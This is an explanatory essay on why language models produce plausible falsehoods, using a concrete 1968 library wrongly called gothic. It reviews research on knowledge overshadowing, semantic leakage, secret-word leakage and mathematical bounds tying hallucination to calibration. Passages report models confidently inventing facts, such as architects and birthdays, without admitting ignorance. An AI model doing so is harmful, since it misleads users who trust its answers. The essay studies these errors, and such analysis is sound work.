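# Why language models confabulate: learned associations that override the facts

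## What the error is, with a building wrongly called gothic

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Much of what these models write is true, but they also produce fluent, plausible statements that are false, which people in the field call hallucinations or, less often, confabulations. Some of these statements contain a stereotyped detail, which is wrong for the thing being described but would be right for many others of the same kind.

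Suppose someone asks a model to describe a university library built in bare concrete in 1968, and the model's answer includes pointed arches, leaded windows and gothic stone. The building has none of these, but many other university libraries do, as do many libraries in novels and prospectuses, so a reader who has never seen the building would notice nothing odd.

The library is an illustration. No published study seems to isolate exactly this mistake, but some document similar ones. *Taking Language Embedded 3D Gaussian Splatting into the Wild* (2025), a paper on searchable 3D models of buildings, describes giving GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, the name of a building and asking for five candidate styles. It notes that GPT-4 occasionally got the style wrong when it had to name one directly. In *ArchGPT*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared models that answer questions about photographs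 of buildings. For one façade, their own model described a round-arched portal and called the style Romanesque, while another model described a pointed arch over the door and called the style Gothic. At least one must have described an arch that the photograph does not show. Wang and colleagues think such models often misidentify the scene first and then describe what they have "recognized", "relying more on language priors than on the pixels".

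Image generators make similar mistakes, and there is better data on them. Ploennigs and Berger (2023), in *Generative AI and the History of Architecture*, had the generator Midjourney draw buildings in 30 styles and then describe its own pictures. It often labelled other styles Gothic but rarely mislabelled Gothic itself, though some of the wrong labels may be fair descriptions of badly drawn buildings. Magrill, Gornstein and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture inside the mirage*, collected 600 images from five generators in January 2025, and two architectural historians scored them. Some of the requests were for capitals, the carved tops of classical columns, in the plain Doric, scrolled Ionic or leafy Corinthian style. The historians accepted 95% of the Corinthian capitals but only 5% of the Doric and Ionic ones. About 60% of the images meant to be Doric or Ionic looked Corinthian.

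Magrill and colleagues suggest that a generator falls back on a "default prototype" when a request is rare in its training pictures. They also observed that generators over-decorate nearly everything, which would favour Corinthian capitals whatever the training pictures contained. Twenty images per type of capital are not enough to tell the two explanations apart, though Doric is not an obscure request, which weakens the first.

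### How a model arrives at a description

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one of them, usually one of the more probable, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers train the model by running real text through it and adjusting its internal numbers so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. Cossio (2025) points out in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* that factual accuracy is not the direct goal of this procedure. The model produces true statements when the true continuation is also the probable one. This happens often, since most text that mentions the capital of France goes on to mention Paris.

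Each token the model writes also becomes part of the input for the next one. Once a description contains the word "gothic", the model is more likely to mention tracery and pointed arches, so one wrong word can lead to a whole paragraph that is internally consistent but wrong.

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, called an instruction-tuned model, often by rewarding answers that human raters, or programs used in their place, score highly.

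When someone asks about the library, the model can get the building's style from stored knowledge, which it learned during training, or from the context, which includes the prompt and any attached document or picture.

Where neither route delivers the style, the model still has a prior, meaning what it expects before it takes the particulars of the case into account. A toy example with invented numbers makes this concrete. Suppose the training text describes 100 college libraries:

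| Style | Descriptions out of 100 (invented) |
|---|---|
| Gothic | 40 |
| Classical | 30 |
| Modern | 20 |
| Other | 10 |

The table counts descriptions of libraries, and writers may well describe gothic ones disproportionately often. A model that had learned these frequencies exactly, and had only "college library" to go on, would give gothic a probability of 40%, which makes it the best single guess even though it is usually wrong. A program that always took the likeliest style would write "gothic" every time and be wrong in 60 of the 100 cases. A program that drew styles in proportion to their probabilities would do worse, and be right only 30% of the time (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30).

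Suppose, again with invented figures, that 12 of the 100 descriptions mention the 1960s. Ten of these describe modern libraries, one describes a classical library, and one describes a gothic library with a new wing. Modern libraries then make up 83% of the 12 and gothic libraries 8%, so a model that made full use of the date would hardly ever write "gothic". Oddly, the description of the concrete library looks as if it came from the table, with the date left out.

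### Four cases that look alike on the page

Whether that really is odd depends on what the question said and what the model had learned. The same wrong sentence can come out of four different situations:

- (a) The user names a real library, and the model never learned its style.
- (b) The user names a real library, and the model did learn its style, but the answer does not draw on it.
- (c) The prompt states the style, or the date and the material, and the answer goes against it.
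- (d) The library is invented, so there is no fact about its style.

Cases (a) and (b) are both factual errors, because the building exists and the answer gets its style wrong. A reader can't tell from the answer which of the two has happened, but further questions may help. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, propose asking the same question in different words, with different instructions or with different settings for picking tokens, without giving hints. If any version produces the right answer, the model could retrieve the fact, and they call the original error a semantic illusion. They take the name from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, to which people readily answer "two" although they know the ark was Noah's. If every version produces a confident wrong answer, they infer that the model lacks the fact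 or can't retrieve it.

The match with (a) and (b) is rough, because a fact that the model stores but never outputs would look absent. Kim and colleagues accept this, and note that a larger set of rewordings can always turn up a right answer that a smaller set missed. The test can also mistake lucky guesses for knowledge when there are few possible answers. A model that guessed styles in the proportions of the table would say "modern" one time in five. Over ten independent guesses, it would be right at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, about 89%, and the test would then count the fact as within reach. Lucky guesses matter much less for questions with thousands of possible answers.

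Case (c) involves a second kind of error. Cossio separates factuality, which is agreement with the world, from faithfulness, which is agreement with the prompt or the documents that came with it. Calling a library gothic when the prompt describes it as modernist is unfaithful, and it is also false if the prompt is correct. But if a user mistakenly writes that a Victorian gothic library dates from 1968, "gothic" is true and still goes against the prompt. The conflict is weaker when the prompt gives only a date and a material, since somebody could have built a gothic library in concrete in 1968, though this is very unlikely.

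A model's answer can have little to do with its context. In May 2025, the programmer Simon Willison gave GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, two blank pages, one white and one black, and asked for a description. It described a red maple leaf and the silhouette of a sitting cat. The full-sized GPT-4.1 correctly described one white image and one black one. The test used only one file, and a maple leaf isn't something usually associated with a blank page, but a missing fact can't explain the error, because the images contained everything the model needed.

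In case (d) the style cannot be a factual error, because there is no real building to describe wrongly. If the user asked for a short story set in a made-up college, gothic stone is a creative choice. If the model presents an invented library as real, the false claim is that the library exists, and the arches are only added detail. Ploennigs and Berger found something similar when they questioned ChatGPT 3.5 about the same 30 styles. It answered for every style and never said that it knew too little. It invented architects for some styles whose architects' names are unknown, such as India's Gupta style.

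The cause may differ between cases. In (a), the model has only its prior, so even an ideal reasoner in that position would have to guess or say that it does not know. In (b) and (c), the information is available to the model, but something keeps it out of the answer. Giving the model a document about the library might therefore fix (a) but do nothing for (c), where the prompt already contained the fact.

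### "Hallucination" or "confabulation"

Hallucination is the more common and broader term, covering any plausible falsehood or unsupported statement that a model produces, and in loose use it covers more. Mike Caulfield, a writer on digital literacy whom Willison quoted in September 2025, called the term "nearly worthless". He complained that it once meant claims made up out of nothing, but people now apply it to any error or imperfect summary. Research papers are not much more consistent. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

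A separate objection to the metaphor is that a person who hallucinates perceives something that isn't there, whereas an AI, according to an article from United Nations University, "is not perceiving reality in the first place". "Confabulation", a term for the false stories that some patients with memory loss tell to fill the gaps, doesn't imply any sense experience. According to *Confabulation* (2024), a paper on the possible value of confabulated output, the word also signals a lack of malicious intent, and many researchers use it interchangeably with "hallucination". Both terms come from psychiatry and liken a program to a person.

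The clinical idea of provoked confabulation, in which someone answers a question they don't know the answer to, fits the library rather well. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) uses it to collect false answers from people. One person, asked about an American retirement account, made up a flat 15% withdrawal tax and compulsory payouts at 65. Every term in that answer belonged to the language of financial regulation, just as gothic stone belongs to the language of college libraries.

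A confabulation is a false but plausible statement that a model produces to fill a gap or fit a pattern, without intent to mislead. (Whether models lie, or "bullshit" in the philosophers' sense, is disputed.) Kim and colleagues use the word only for errors about facts the model cannot access, which would leave out case (b). The wider definition covers (a), (b) and most of (c), which suits this stage of the inquiry, when nobody yet knows which case the gothic library belongs to.

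Researchers have offered three main explanations for errors of this kind. The first is that a common association, here between university libraries and gothic stone, overrides the particular fact even when the model has stored it or the prompt supplies it, which would account for (b) and (c). The second is that the model lacks the fact and guesses from its prior, which is case (a). The third is post-training. Human raters tend to prefer text that feels familiar, so training on their preferences favours typical descriptions, which could bias the answer in any of the four cases, including (d).

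## First explanation: a common association crowds out the particular fact

According to the first explanation, the model described the 1968 library as gothic because its training data contained so many gothic university libraries that the date had little effect on its answer.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, called this knowledge overshadowing. They observed that models make such mistakes even when every sentence in the training text is true. A model can produce a falsehood by joining the beginning of one true statement it has learned to the end of another. In one of their examples, a user asks for female researchers in deep learning and the model names Yoshua Bengio, a prominent male researcher in the field.

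Their definition uses probabilities. Suppose a prompt contains two conditions, A and B. Condition A overshadows B when

p(answer | A and B) ≈ p(answer | A),

so that the model answers much as it would if B were missing. For the library, A is "university library" and B is "built in 1968".

Zhang and colleagues tested whether such errors reflect the makeup of the training text by questioning OLMo-7B, whose training text is public. When they asked for outstanding female AI scientists, it gave one right name along with a journalist and two men. The training text contained 431 mentions of the more common combination and none of the rarer one. When they asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for relativity, it answered Einstein, though the counts were much closer, at 11,365 to 7,265. The overshadowed combination was the rarer one in all five of their examples, but five chosen examples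 can't show that errors become more frequent as the imbalance grows. The zero count also has a simpler possible explanation, which is that the model had hardly anything to learn from.

### Measuring it on the library

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, turned the idea into something that can be measured. They work with pairs of statements that share most of their words, differ in a few, and lead to different answers. For the library, with invented probabilities, a pair might look like this:

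| | Common case | Rare case |
|---|---|---|
| Shared part | university library built in … | university library built in … |
| Distinguishing part | 1890 | 1968 |
| Right answer | gothic | modern |
| Probability that the model writes "gothic" | 0.60 | 0.38 |

The recall rate, RR, is the probability of the common answer where it is right, here 0.60. The hallucination rate, HR, is the probability of the same answer where it is wrong, here 0.38. Dividing one by the other gives the relative hallucination rate:

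R = HR / RR = 0.38 / 0.60 ≈ 0.63

The division adjusts for how well the model learned the common answer. A model that wrote "gothic" 10% of the time for 1890 and 9% for 1968 would have a low HR, but its R would be 0.9 because the date made almost no difference.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the common answer is always wrong for the rare prompt, so a perfect model has an R of 0. For real libraries, the common answer is sometimes right. One of the twelve invented descriptions that mention the 1960s was of a gothic library, so a model that used the date perfectly would still have an R of about 0.14 (0.083 / 0.60).

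R can also understate the problem. In the invented example, the ideal guesser gave gothic a probability of 40% when it had only "college library" to go on. If the model behind the table does the same, then adding the date 1968 lowered that probability by just two points, to 38%. By the 2024 definition, the date is then almost completely overshadowed, although an R of 0.63 could be read as partial success.

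Zhang and colleagues expected R to depend on two properties of the data. One is popularity, P, the number of training statements with the common answer divided by the number with the rare one. With 40 gothic and 20 modern descriptions, P is 2. The other is relative length, L, which compares the whole prompt with the part that sets the case apart:

L = (length of shared part + length of distinguishing part) / length of distinguishing part

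If we count words instead of tokens, the prompt "Describe the architecture of the university library built in 1968" has ten words, and only the date is distinctive, so L is 10. If the user writes "built in bare concrete in 1968", the prompt has thirteen words, three of them distinctive. L falls to about 4.3, so overshadowing should be weaker.

### The log-linear law

To test this, they trained models from scratch on strings of tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary. The "facts" were arbitrary, for instance that one particular token follows a particular string of five. Nobody can count all the ways in which English text conveys that a library is gothic, but with random strings the researchers knew exactly how many common and rare statements a model had seen, and none of the statements was false. (The text of the paper puts the training data at 19.6 million tokens and a table in it at 1.96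 million.)

They varied popularity from 2:1 to 100:1 and relative length from 1:1 to 100:1, and used models from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. In each case R rose in a straight line when they plotted it against the logarithm of the quantity they were varying. For popularity, the law is

R(P) = α log(P / P_c),

where α and P_c are constants that the researchers fit to the data. The laws for length and model size have the same form.

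Under such a law, every doubling of the ratio adds the same amount to R. If R were 0.30 at a ratio of 2:1 and 0.40 at 4:1, it would be 0.50 at 8:1 and about 0.86 at 100:1. The line has to flatten eventually, since a model can't give the wrong answer more than 100% of the time. In the 2024 paper's random-token tests, Meta's Llama-2-7B had already reached 100% at a ratio of 100:1.

Zhang and colleagues then used the curves from the random strings to predict how often models would err after further training on English sentences. The sentences covered dates, places, gender, negation, arithmetic, logic and altered proverbs, and their facts were mostly invented so that the models could not already know them. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0% in relative terms, or about four percentage points if the true error rate was 50%.

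That is impressive for a law derived from meaningless strings, but the English sentences had much the same structure as the strings. In the sample for places, five unrelated events all have the answer "Dubai" and a sixth has the answer "Istanbul". Nothing in the events points to either city, so a model that has seen them will tend to answer "Dubai" for events in general. Similarly, a model could learn from five gothic university libraries that such libraries are gothic, and then misdescribe a sixth built in another style. The 8.0% shows that the law carries over to artificial English like this, but nobody can yet measure popularity precisely in ordinary text, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

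The effect was large in the 2024 paper's fine-tuning tests. For Llama-2-7B, the relative rate on questions about when an event happened rose from 45.7% to 70.5% as the ratio increased from 10:1 to 100:1. On questions containing "not", it was 72.7% even at 10:1.

The evidence on model size is weaker. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that larger models overshadow more, and the 2025 law includes size as a variable. But the cleanest comparison is within Pythia, a family of models built alike in several sizes. In the 2024 random-token tests, the average rate was 77.3% for the smallest Pythia model and 82.1% for the largest, which has more than seventeen times as many parameters. At 100:1 the smallest model had the higher rate, 95.8% against 92.7%. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B averaged about 90%, but other developers made them, and they differ from Pythia in more than size. (Whether larger and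 newer models make fewer factual errors overall is a separate matter.)

### Why a common pattern might spread too far

Zhang and colleagues regard overshadowing as a side effect of generalisation, which means applying learned patterns to new cases. It is reasonable for a model trained on many examples of gothic libraries to predict that the next one will be gothic, but the same pattern leads to the mistake about the concrete one.

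Their theoretical argument starts from a standard result in statistics, which puts an upper limit on the errors a model will make on new examples. For the popular statements, one term in that limit is

√(log(1/δ) / 2m),

where m is the number of popular statements and δ is the small probability that the limit fails to hold. With a hundred times as many statements, the term shrinks to a tenth. They derive that the limit also falls as the shared part of the prompt gets longer. The common pattern therefore generalises better under the very conditions in which overshadowing gets worse.

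This is suggestive at most. The limit directly concerns only errors on the popular statements. Its term for popularity also shrinks with the square root of m, so a logarithmic law doesn't follow from it. An experiment in the 2024 paper is more persuasive. Zhang and colleagues varied the strength of weight decay, a training technique that keeps a model's internal numbers small and usually helps it generalise. Stronger weight decay produced more overshadowing.

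### Examples from ordinary prompts

The 2025 paper also gives examples from larger models. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o how likely a cat was to be alive if someone had put a *dead* cat in Schrödinger's box, it correctly answered 0%. When they used a longer prompt that listed the dead cat along with the radioactive material and the rest of the apparatus, it answered 50%, the textbook answer for a cat that goes in alive. They attribute the change to relative length, since the word "dead" made up a smaller part of the second prompt. But the second prompt also looked much more like the famous thought experiment, which might explain the change too.

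When asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered with Bengio, who works in Canada. Zhang and colleagues think that "machine learning" overshadowed "African". Single answers like this show that the mistake happens, but not how often.

Researchers have measured how often models succeed at a related task, in which the prompt itself supplies the unusual fact. A dataset called MemoTrap includes requests to finish a proverb with the wrong word, for example to end "actions speak louder than" with "thoughts". Llama-2-7B-chat gave the required ending only 28.8% of the time when it always picked the most probable token. In another dataset, NQ-Swap, each question is about a document in which one name has been replaced with another. The same model gave the replacement name 8.5% of the time. Exact-match scoring probably counted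 some acceptable answers as wrong, and this is a small model from 2023, but the results show that a model can contradict a fact stated in its prompt.

Both datasets resemble case (c), where the prompt states the library's style, or its date and material, and the answer contradicts that information. But the proverb is a fixed string of words that appears many times in the model's training data, and "university library" leads to "gothic" far less regularly.

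The random tokens also differ from the library's details in having no associations outside the statements in which they occur. "1968" and "bare concrete" occur in many descriptions of modern buildings, so they make the right answer more likely even if the model has never read about this library. The law therefore probably overstates the danger when the prompt gives the date and the material. It fits better when the prompt gives only the name of a little-known library, because that name, like a random token, may occur in just a few statements. This is case (b), in which the model learned the style but does not use it in its answer.

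### Semantic leakage

In overshadowing, a relevant part of the prompt has too little influence, but an irrelevant part can also have too much. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) named this semantic leakage in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*. When they gave GPT-4o the words "He likes yellow. He works as a", it continued with "school bus driver". When a prompt said that a man liked koalas, the completion gave his favourite food as eucalyptus leaves. A word can even leak a meaning it doesn't have in the prompt. After a sentence in which someone gives a project "the green light", GPT-3.5 described an envelope as bright green.

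In the library example, leakage might start with a sentence about the library's collection of gothic novels. The novels have nothing to do with the windows, but the word "gothic" could make the model more likely to describe pointed arches.

Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 test prompts, each with a matching control prompt that left out the irrelevant concept. The control for the koala prompt was simply "His favorite food is". They ran both prompts on 13 models from the GPT and Llama families, up to ten times at each of four temperatures. (Temperature is a setting that determines how often the program picks less probable tokens.) A separate program then measured how close in meaning each answer was to the concept, "koalas", and scored each pair of answers:

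- 1 if the answer to the test prompt was closer to the concept
- 0 if the answer to the control prompt was closer
- 0.5 if they were equally close

The Leak-Rate is the average score, as a percentage. If mentioning koalas has no effect, each answer is as likely as the other to be closer to "koalas", and ties count as half, so the average is 50%.

Suppose that a share q of the pairs always leak and the rest split evenly. The Leak-Rate is then q + (1 − q)/2, so a Leak-Rate of 75% means that half of the pairs always leak, not that three answers in four leak.

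All 13 models scored above 50% on all three similarity measures that Gonen and colleagues used, with averages from 61.2% to 85.5%. GPT-4o scored 76.9% on BERTScore, which compares texts token by token. For the Llama models, leakage was generally higher at lower temperatures, and highest when the program always took the most probable token. The leaking word is therefore often the most probable one, so chance selection of improbable words can't be the cause.

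According to human judges, GPT-4o leaked at similar rates even when the concept was in Chinese or Hebrew and the rest of the prompt was in English. So the association seems to link meanings, not only words that often appear together in English text.

#### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Five of the Llama models came in two versions, a base model and an instruction-tuned one. The tuned version leaked more in each pair:

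| Model | Base, BERTScore | Tuned, BERTScore | Base, OpenAI measure | Tuned, OpenAI measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 66.8 | 72.6 | 72.8 | 77.8 |
| Llama-2-13B | 70.4 | 71.5 | 73.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama-2-70B | 71.9 | 75.4 | 75.9 | 78.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.6 | 78.1 | 75.5 | 81.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 71.6 | 76.3 | 75.2 | 77.3 |

The difference for Llama-2-13B on BERTScore was not statistically significant. Gonen and colleagues suspect that post-training rewards answers that seem specific and informative, and that "school bus driver" seems more informative than "teacher". They did not test this. Their explanation would fit with typicality bias, human raters' preference for familiar text, but it is a different idea.

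Post-training cannot be the main source, however. On BERTScore, where 50% means no leakage, the base models average 70.1% and the tuned ones 74.8%, so about four fifths of the effect is present before post-training begins.

Even the remaining fifth may be partly due to how tuned models answer. They sometimes comment on a prompt instead of completing it, and a comment that mentions koalas again will score as close to "koalas". *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash commented on the prompt in roughly a third of its responses, and used a stricter instruction to prevent this. Gonen and colleagues removed repeated prompts and cut each answer after the first full stop, which would have caught some of these comments but not all.

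### When the concept belongs to somebody else

One defence of the models is that they are drawing a sensible, if exaggerated, picture of a person. Somebody who likes yellow might enjoy driving a yellow bus. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving the concept to a different person. Their prompts came in three versions:

- "He likes koalas. His favorite food is"
- "Henry likes koalas. Henry's favorite food is"
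- "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is"

If the models were building a profile of Michael, Henry's taste in animals should not affect their answers about Michael. Each version had 246 concept prompts. In the third version, all nine models still had Leak-Rates above 50%, and four leaked more than they did when the concept and the question concerned the same person.

In a similar test, Chen and colleagues gave the models a sentence about an unnamed person and asked for the person's likely gender. In the direct version, for example, someone shopped at a cosmetics store, and in the indirect version someone walked past one. Shopping there is some evidence of gender, so a shift towards "female" is partly reasonable. Walking past is hardly any evidence, but across all their concepts, male and female, the shift towards the stereotype was 73% as large as in the direct version. In the indirect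 version, concepts associated with women raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%.

They conclude that the mere presence of a concept is enough, and that this rules out a coherent profile. It does rule out a profile of one person, but not a looser kind of coherence, because people who write two sentences side by side usually mean them to be related. A story that opens with Henry's koalas is more likely than most to mention eucalyptus, no matter which character eats it. A model trained to continue text would learn that pattern.

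Either way, the model could describe the concrete library as gothic because of a word the prompt uses for something else, such as the chapel next door. That would be an error even if the user had given the library's date and material.

### How much of it is ordinary coherence

In *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, Smilga (2025) defends some leakage more directly. She tested four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using the original prompts and 720 new ones about colours. The smallest model usually leaked least, but leakage didn't rise steadily with size, and the second-largest model often leaked most. On the original prompts, for example, leakage measured with BERTScore was 69.3% for the smallest model, 83.0% for the second-largest and 74.8% for the largest.

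The smallest model scored low partly because its continuations varied so little. It continued "She saw a" with a tree in the yard whether the house in the prompt was black, green, brown or orange. Larger models varied the continuation with the colour. Smilga concludes that leakage is a by-product of learned associations that can also make text richer and more responsive to its context.

Her example shows why a low Leak-Rate is not enough. A model that ignored the first sentence of every prompt would have a perfect score of 50%, but it would also ignore the library's date. Ignoring part of the prompt can reduce leakage while worsening overshadowing, so a good description needs a model that responds to the right parts of the prompt.

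Smilga also found that the score can count legitimate repetition as leakage. If the prompt says the house is green and the model answers that the woman sees a "green house", the answer is close to the concept because it repeats a relevant detail from the prompt. The second-largest model often did this, which explains most of its high score.

The Leak-Rate has a more basic problem: it picks up any influence, while Gonen and colleagues define leakage as an *undue* influence, stronger than one would expect in natural text. Human writers would probably also score above 50%, since psychologists have found that one word can prime people for related ones. Gonen and colleagues did not collect continuations from people, so the study can't show how much of a model's 75% is excessive. They also chose concepts with strong associations, so the scores don't measure how often leakage occurs in everyday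 use.

Human judges also found the effect, though perhaps a smaller one. Two annotators who did not know the study's purpose compared the answers, and for the tuned Llama-3-70B their judgements gave a Leak-Rate of 66.7%, against 71.2% to 77.3% from the automatic measures. By the arithmetic above, 66.7% would mean about a third of the pairs leaked. The annotators' judgements correlated fairly well with each other (a rank correlation of 0.68) but only moderately with BERTScore (0.39).

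Many of the models in these studies are small or old by the standards of 2026. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) used more recent ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They gave each model a secret word, told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a short story. Then they showed a model two stories and asked which one went with a given word, so guessing would be right half the time. No story contained its secret word, but for four of the five main models, the model reading the stories picked the right one 70% to 79% of the time. With "lighthouse" as the secret, Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

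This avoids the main weakness of the koala prompts, because the models had explicit instructions to keep the word out of the story. GPT-5.4 was the exception, with the reader choosing correctly only 42% of the time. That is significantly below chance and suggests that the secret pushed its stories away from the theme.

How much the secret leaked depended heavily on the kind of text. Short jokes didn't reveal it, since the models tended to tell the same stock jokes whatever the secret was. Five-paragraph essays leaked it clearly in only one of the five models. Holtzman and West think that a story leaves many choices open, such as the setting and the characters, and that the secret influences which option a model picks when several are about equally good. If so, an atmospheric description of the library is more at risk than a one-line answer about its style, because the model has to fill in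 the windows, the light and the furniture.

In the same test, Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no leakage, while one with 70 billion showed it 84% of the time. This is weaker evidence that leakage grows with size than it appears, because by default each model read its own stories. If that was so here, the small models may have scored low partly because they were poor at detecting leaks. Llama models of the same two small sizes did leak in the koala tests of Chen and colleagues, which didn't depend on a reader's guesses.

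### Did the model ever learn the rare fact?

The first explanation assumes that the model knows both the common answer and the rare one, and that the common one overrides the rare one. But R only measures how often the common answer appears, so it would be just as high if the model had never properly learned the rare answer.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, give reason to take that possibility seriously. They trained Pythia models of four sizes on random-token data like that used for the overshadowing law, and measured the relative rate after every pass through the data instead of only at the end. In many runs, the rate climbed to nearly 100% early, stayed there for a while, and eventually fell to 0%. Larger models started making the error sooner and also stopped sooner.

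According to this explanation, each training adjustment reduces the model's total error on the training text. At the start, common statements account for most of that error, so the model learns them first and applies them to the rare cases as well. Once it has learned them, most of the remaining error comes from the rare statements, and the model then learns those.

This is hard to reconcile with the log-linear law. Zhang and colleagues trained models until they stopped improving and found more overshadowing at higher popularity ratios and in larger models. Huang and colleagues found that models recovered faster under both conditions. The two experiments are not quite comparable, because Huang and colleagues kept the total amount of data fixed, so a higher ratio left fewer rare facts for the model to learn. But if enough training removes the error, the law may describe a stage of learning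 rather than a permanent feature of language models.

Huang and colleagues suspect that large commercial models never complete the recovery for many rare facts, because their training text is so vast and varied. More varied data did slow the recovery in the group's experiments, but those used a few million random tokens, so applying the result to models trained on trillions of tokens of real text is an extrapolation.

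The researchers also examined the models' attention heads, which control how much the processing of one token draws on the others. When overshadowing declined, more heads focused on the distinguishing token, and when it grew, fewer did. In the library example, this would mean that the model needs heads that pick out "1968". The finding is a correlation, but it gives researchers a way to check whether the model ignored the date.

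In another test, they removed some of the internal connections in a 410-million-parameter model that was giving the common answer to a rare prompt. The model then gave the right answer, so it must have stored something about the rare fact. This is the best evidence here that the common association and the rare fact really do compete, but it comes from only a few prompts, and they chose how many connections to keep by searching for a number that favoured the rare answer over the common one.

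For a little-known library, a high rate of "gothic" answers could still mean either that the common association crowded out a fact the model had learned (case b) or that the model never properly learned the fact (case a).

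## Second explanation: the model lacks the fact and guesses

According to the second explanation, the model never learned the library's style, so there was no correct answer for "gothic" to override. On this account, the model guessed the answer that seemed most likely to be right, like a student who hasn't read the chapter.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper by four researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI, gives this explanation a mathematical form. In the opening example, they asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the four, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

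### Why a good predictor makes things up

Kalai and colleagues assume that every statement in the training text is true, and ask whether a model can then predict new text well without producing falsehoods. A model that answered everything with "I don't know" or only recited its training text would never produce a falsehood, but it would be poor at predicting new text, which is what pretraining rewards.

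They answer it by comparing generating statements with the easier task of judging them, called the Is-It-Valid problem. Half of the test cases are true statements from the same source as the training text, and half are falsehoods picked at random from all the plausible ones. The task is to label each case valid or an error. Any language model can do this, though imperfectly, by labeling a statement valid when it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where E is the set of plausible falsehoods and |E| is their number.

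Their main result links the two tasks:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

- err is the probability that a statement generated by the model is false.
- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid cases that the model labels wrongly.
- |V| is the number of valid statements, and |E| is the number of plausible false ones.
- δ (delta) measures miscalibration. Take all the statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, and add up those probabilities. Then add up the probabilities of the same statements in the source of the training text. δ is the difference between the two sums.

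For example, suppose a model is asked for the birthday of someone who never appears in the training text. Leaving aside leap years and the answer "I don't know", there is one right date and 364 wrong ones. With no information about the date, the model gives each one a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it labels every date an error. This label is wrong only for the true date, which makes up half of the test cases, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

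The general proof considers both kinds of labelling mistake. Some false statements are above the threshold, meaning that the model generates each of them with a probability greater than 1/|E|, which is how often each one appears among the randomly picked falsehoods.

The other mistakes are true statements below the threshold. A well-calibrated model gives everything below the threshold about the same total probability as these statements have in the training source. The true statements get at most |V|/|E| of probability in total, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest has to go to falsehoods. The factor of 2 arises because each kind of mistake can occur in only half of the test cases.

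The bound has little force unless δ is small. Suppose the model gave too little probability, overall, to the statements above the threshold. Multiplying those probabilities by a number slightly above 1, and shrinking the others to match, would make the training text more probable, and pretraining adjusts the model in whatever direction achieves that. By the end there should be little left to gain this way. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 point in the same direction. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, and the match was worse after post-training. (Calibration on multiple-choice tests is related to δ but isn't the same quantity.)

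The result does not make hallucination inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be a badly calibrated predictor of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also says that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. The bound applies to any model, but there is good reason to expect a small δ only for base models.

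### Facts that appear only once

The bound is useful only with an estimate of err_iiv. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) had already found a way to estimate the error rate directly for what they call arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. Their example is a sentence about who ate a tuna sandwich, where, and why. The 2025 paper extends the result to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know".

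Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are of people whose birthday comes up only once. The chance that the next mention will be of somebody new is then about 200/1,000, or 20%, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. A sample with many names that occur only once has probably missed many more. About 20% of birthday prompts will be about people who don't appear in the training text, and a calibrated base model will get nearly all of those wrong.

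The paper's best-known example follows from this. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, one should expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The errors need not be about the people mentioned once, even in the idealised model. The number of people mentioned once is used to estimate how many others never appear in the training data.

In full, with N training examples, the theorem is

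err ≥ sr − 2 / min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

with a probability of at least 99%. Here sr is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question gets an answer exactly once, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays that number is 364, so the second term is about half a percentage point. The third term depends heavily on the amount of data. With 10,000 examples it is 90 points and the theorem guarantees nothing. With 100 million it is about 1.5 points, which gives a floor of 18% for a perfectly calibrated model with a singleton rate of 20%. The "at least 20%" of the example leaves out these corrections.

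Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can have an error rate roughly as low as the singleton rate. With 100 million examples and the same 20% singleton rate, some calibrated model would have an error rate of at most about 20.1%. So for facts of this kind, the singleton rate is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can reach.

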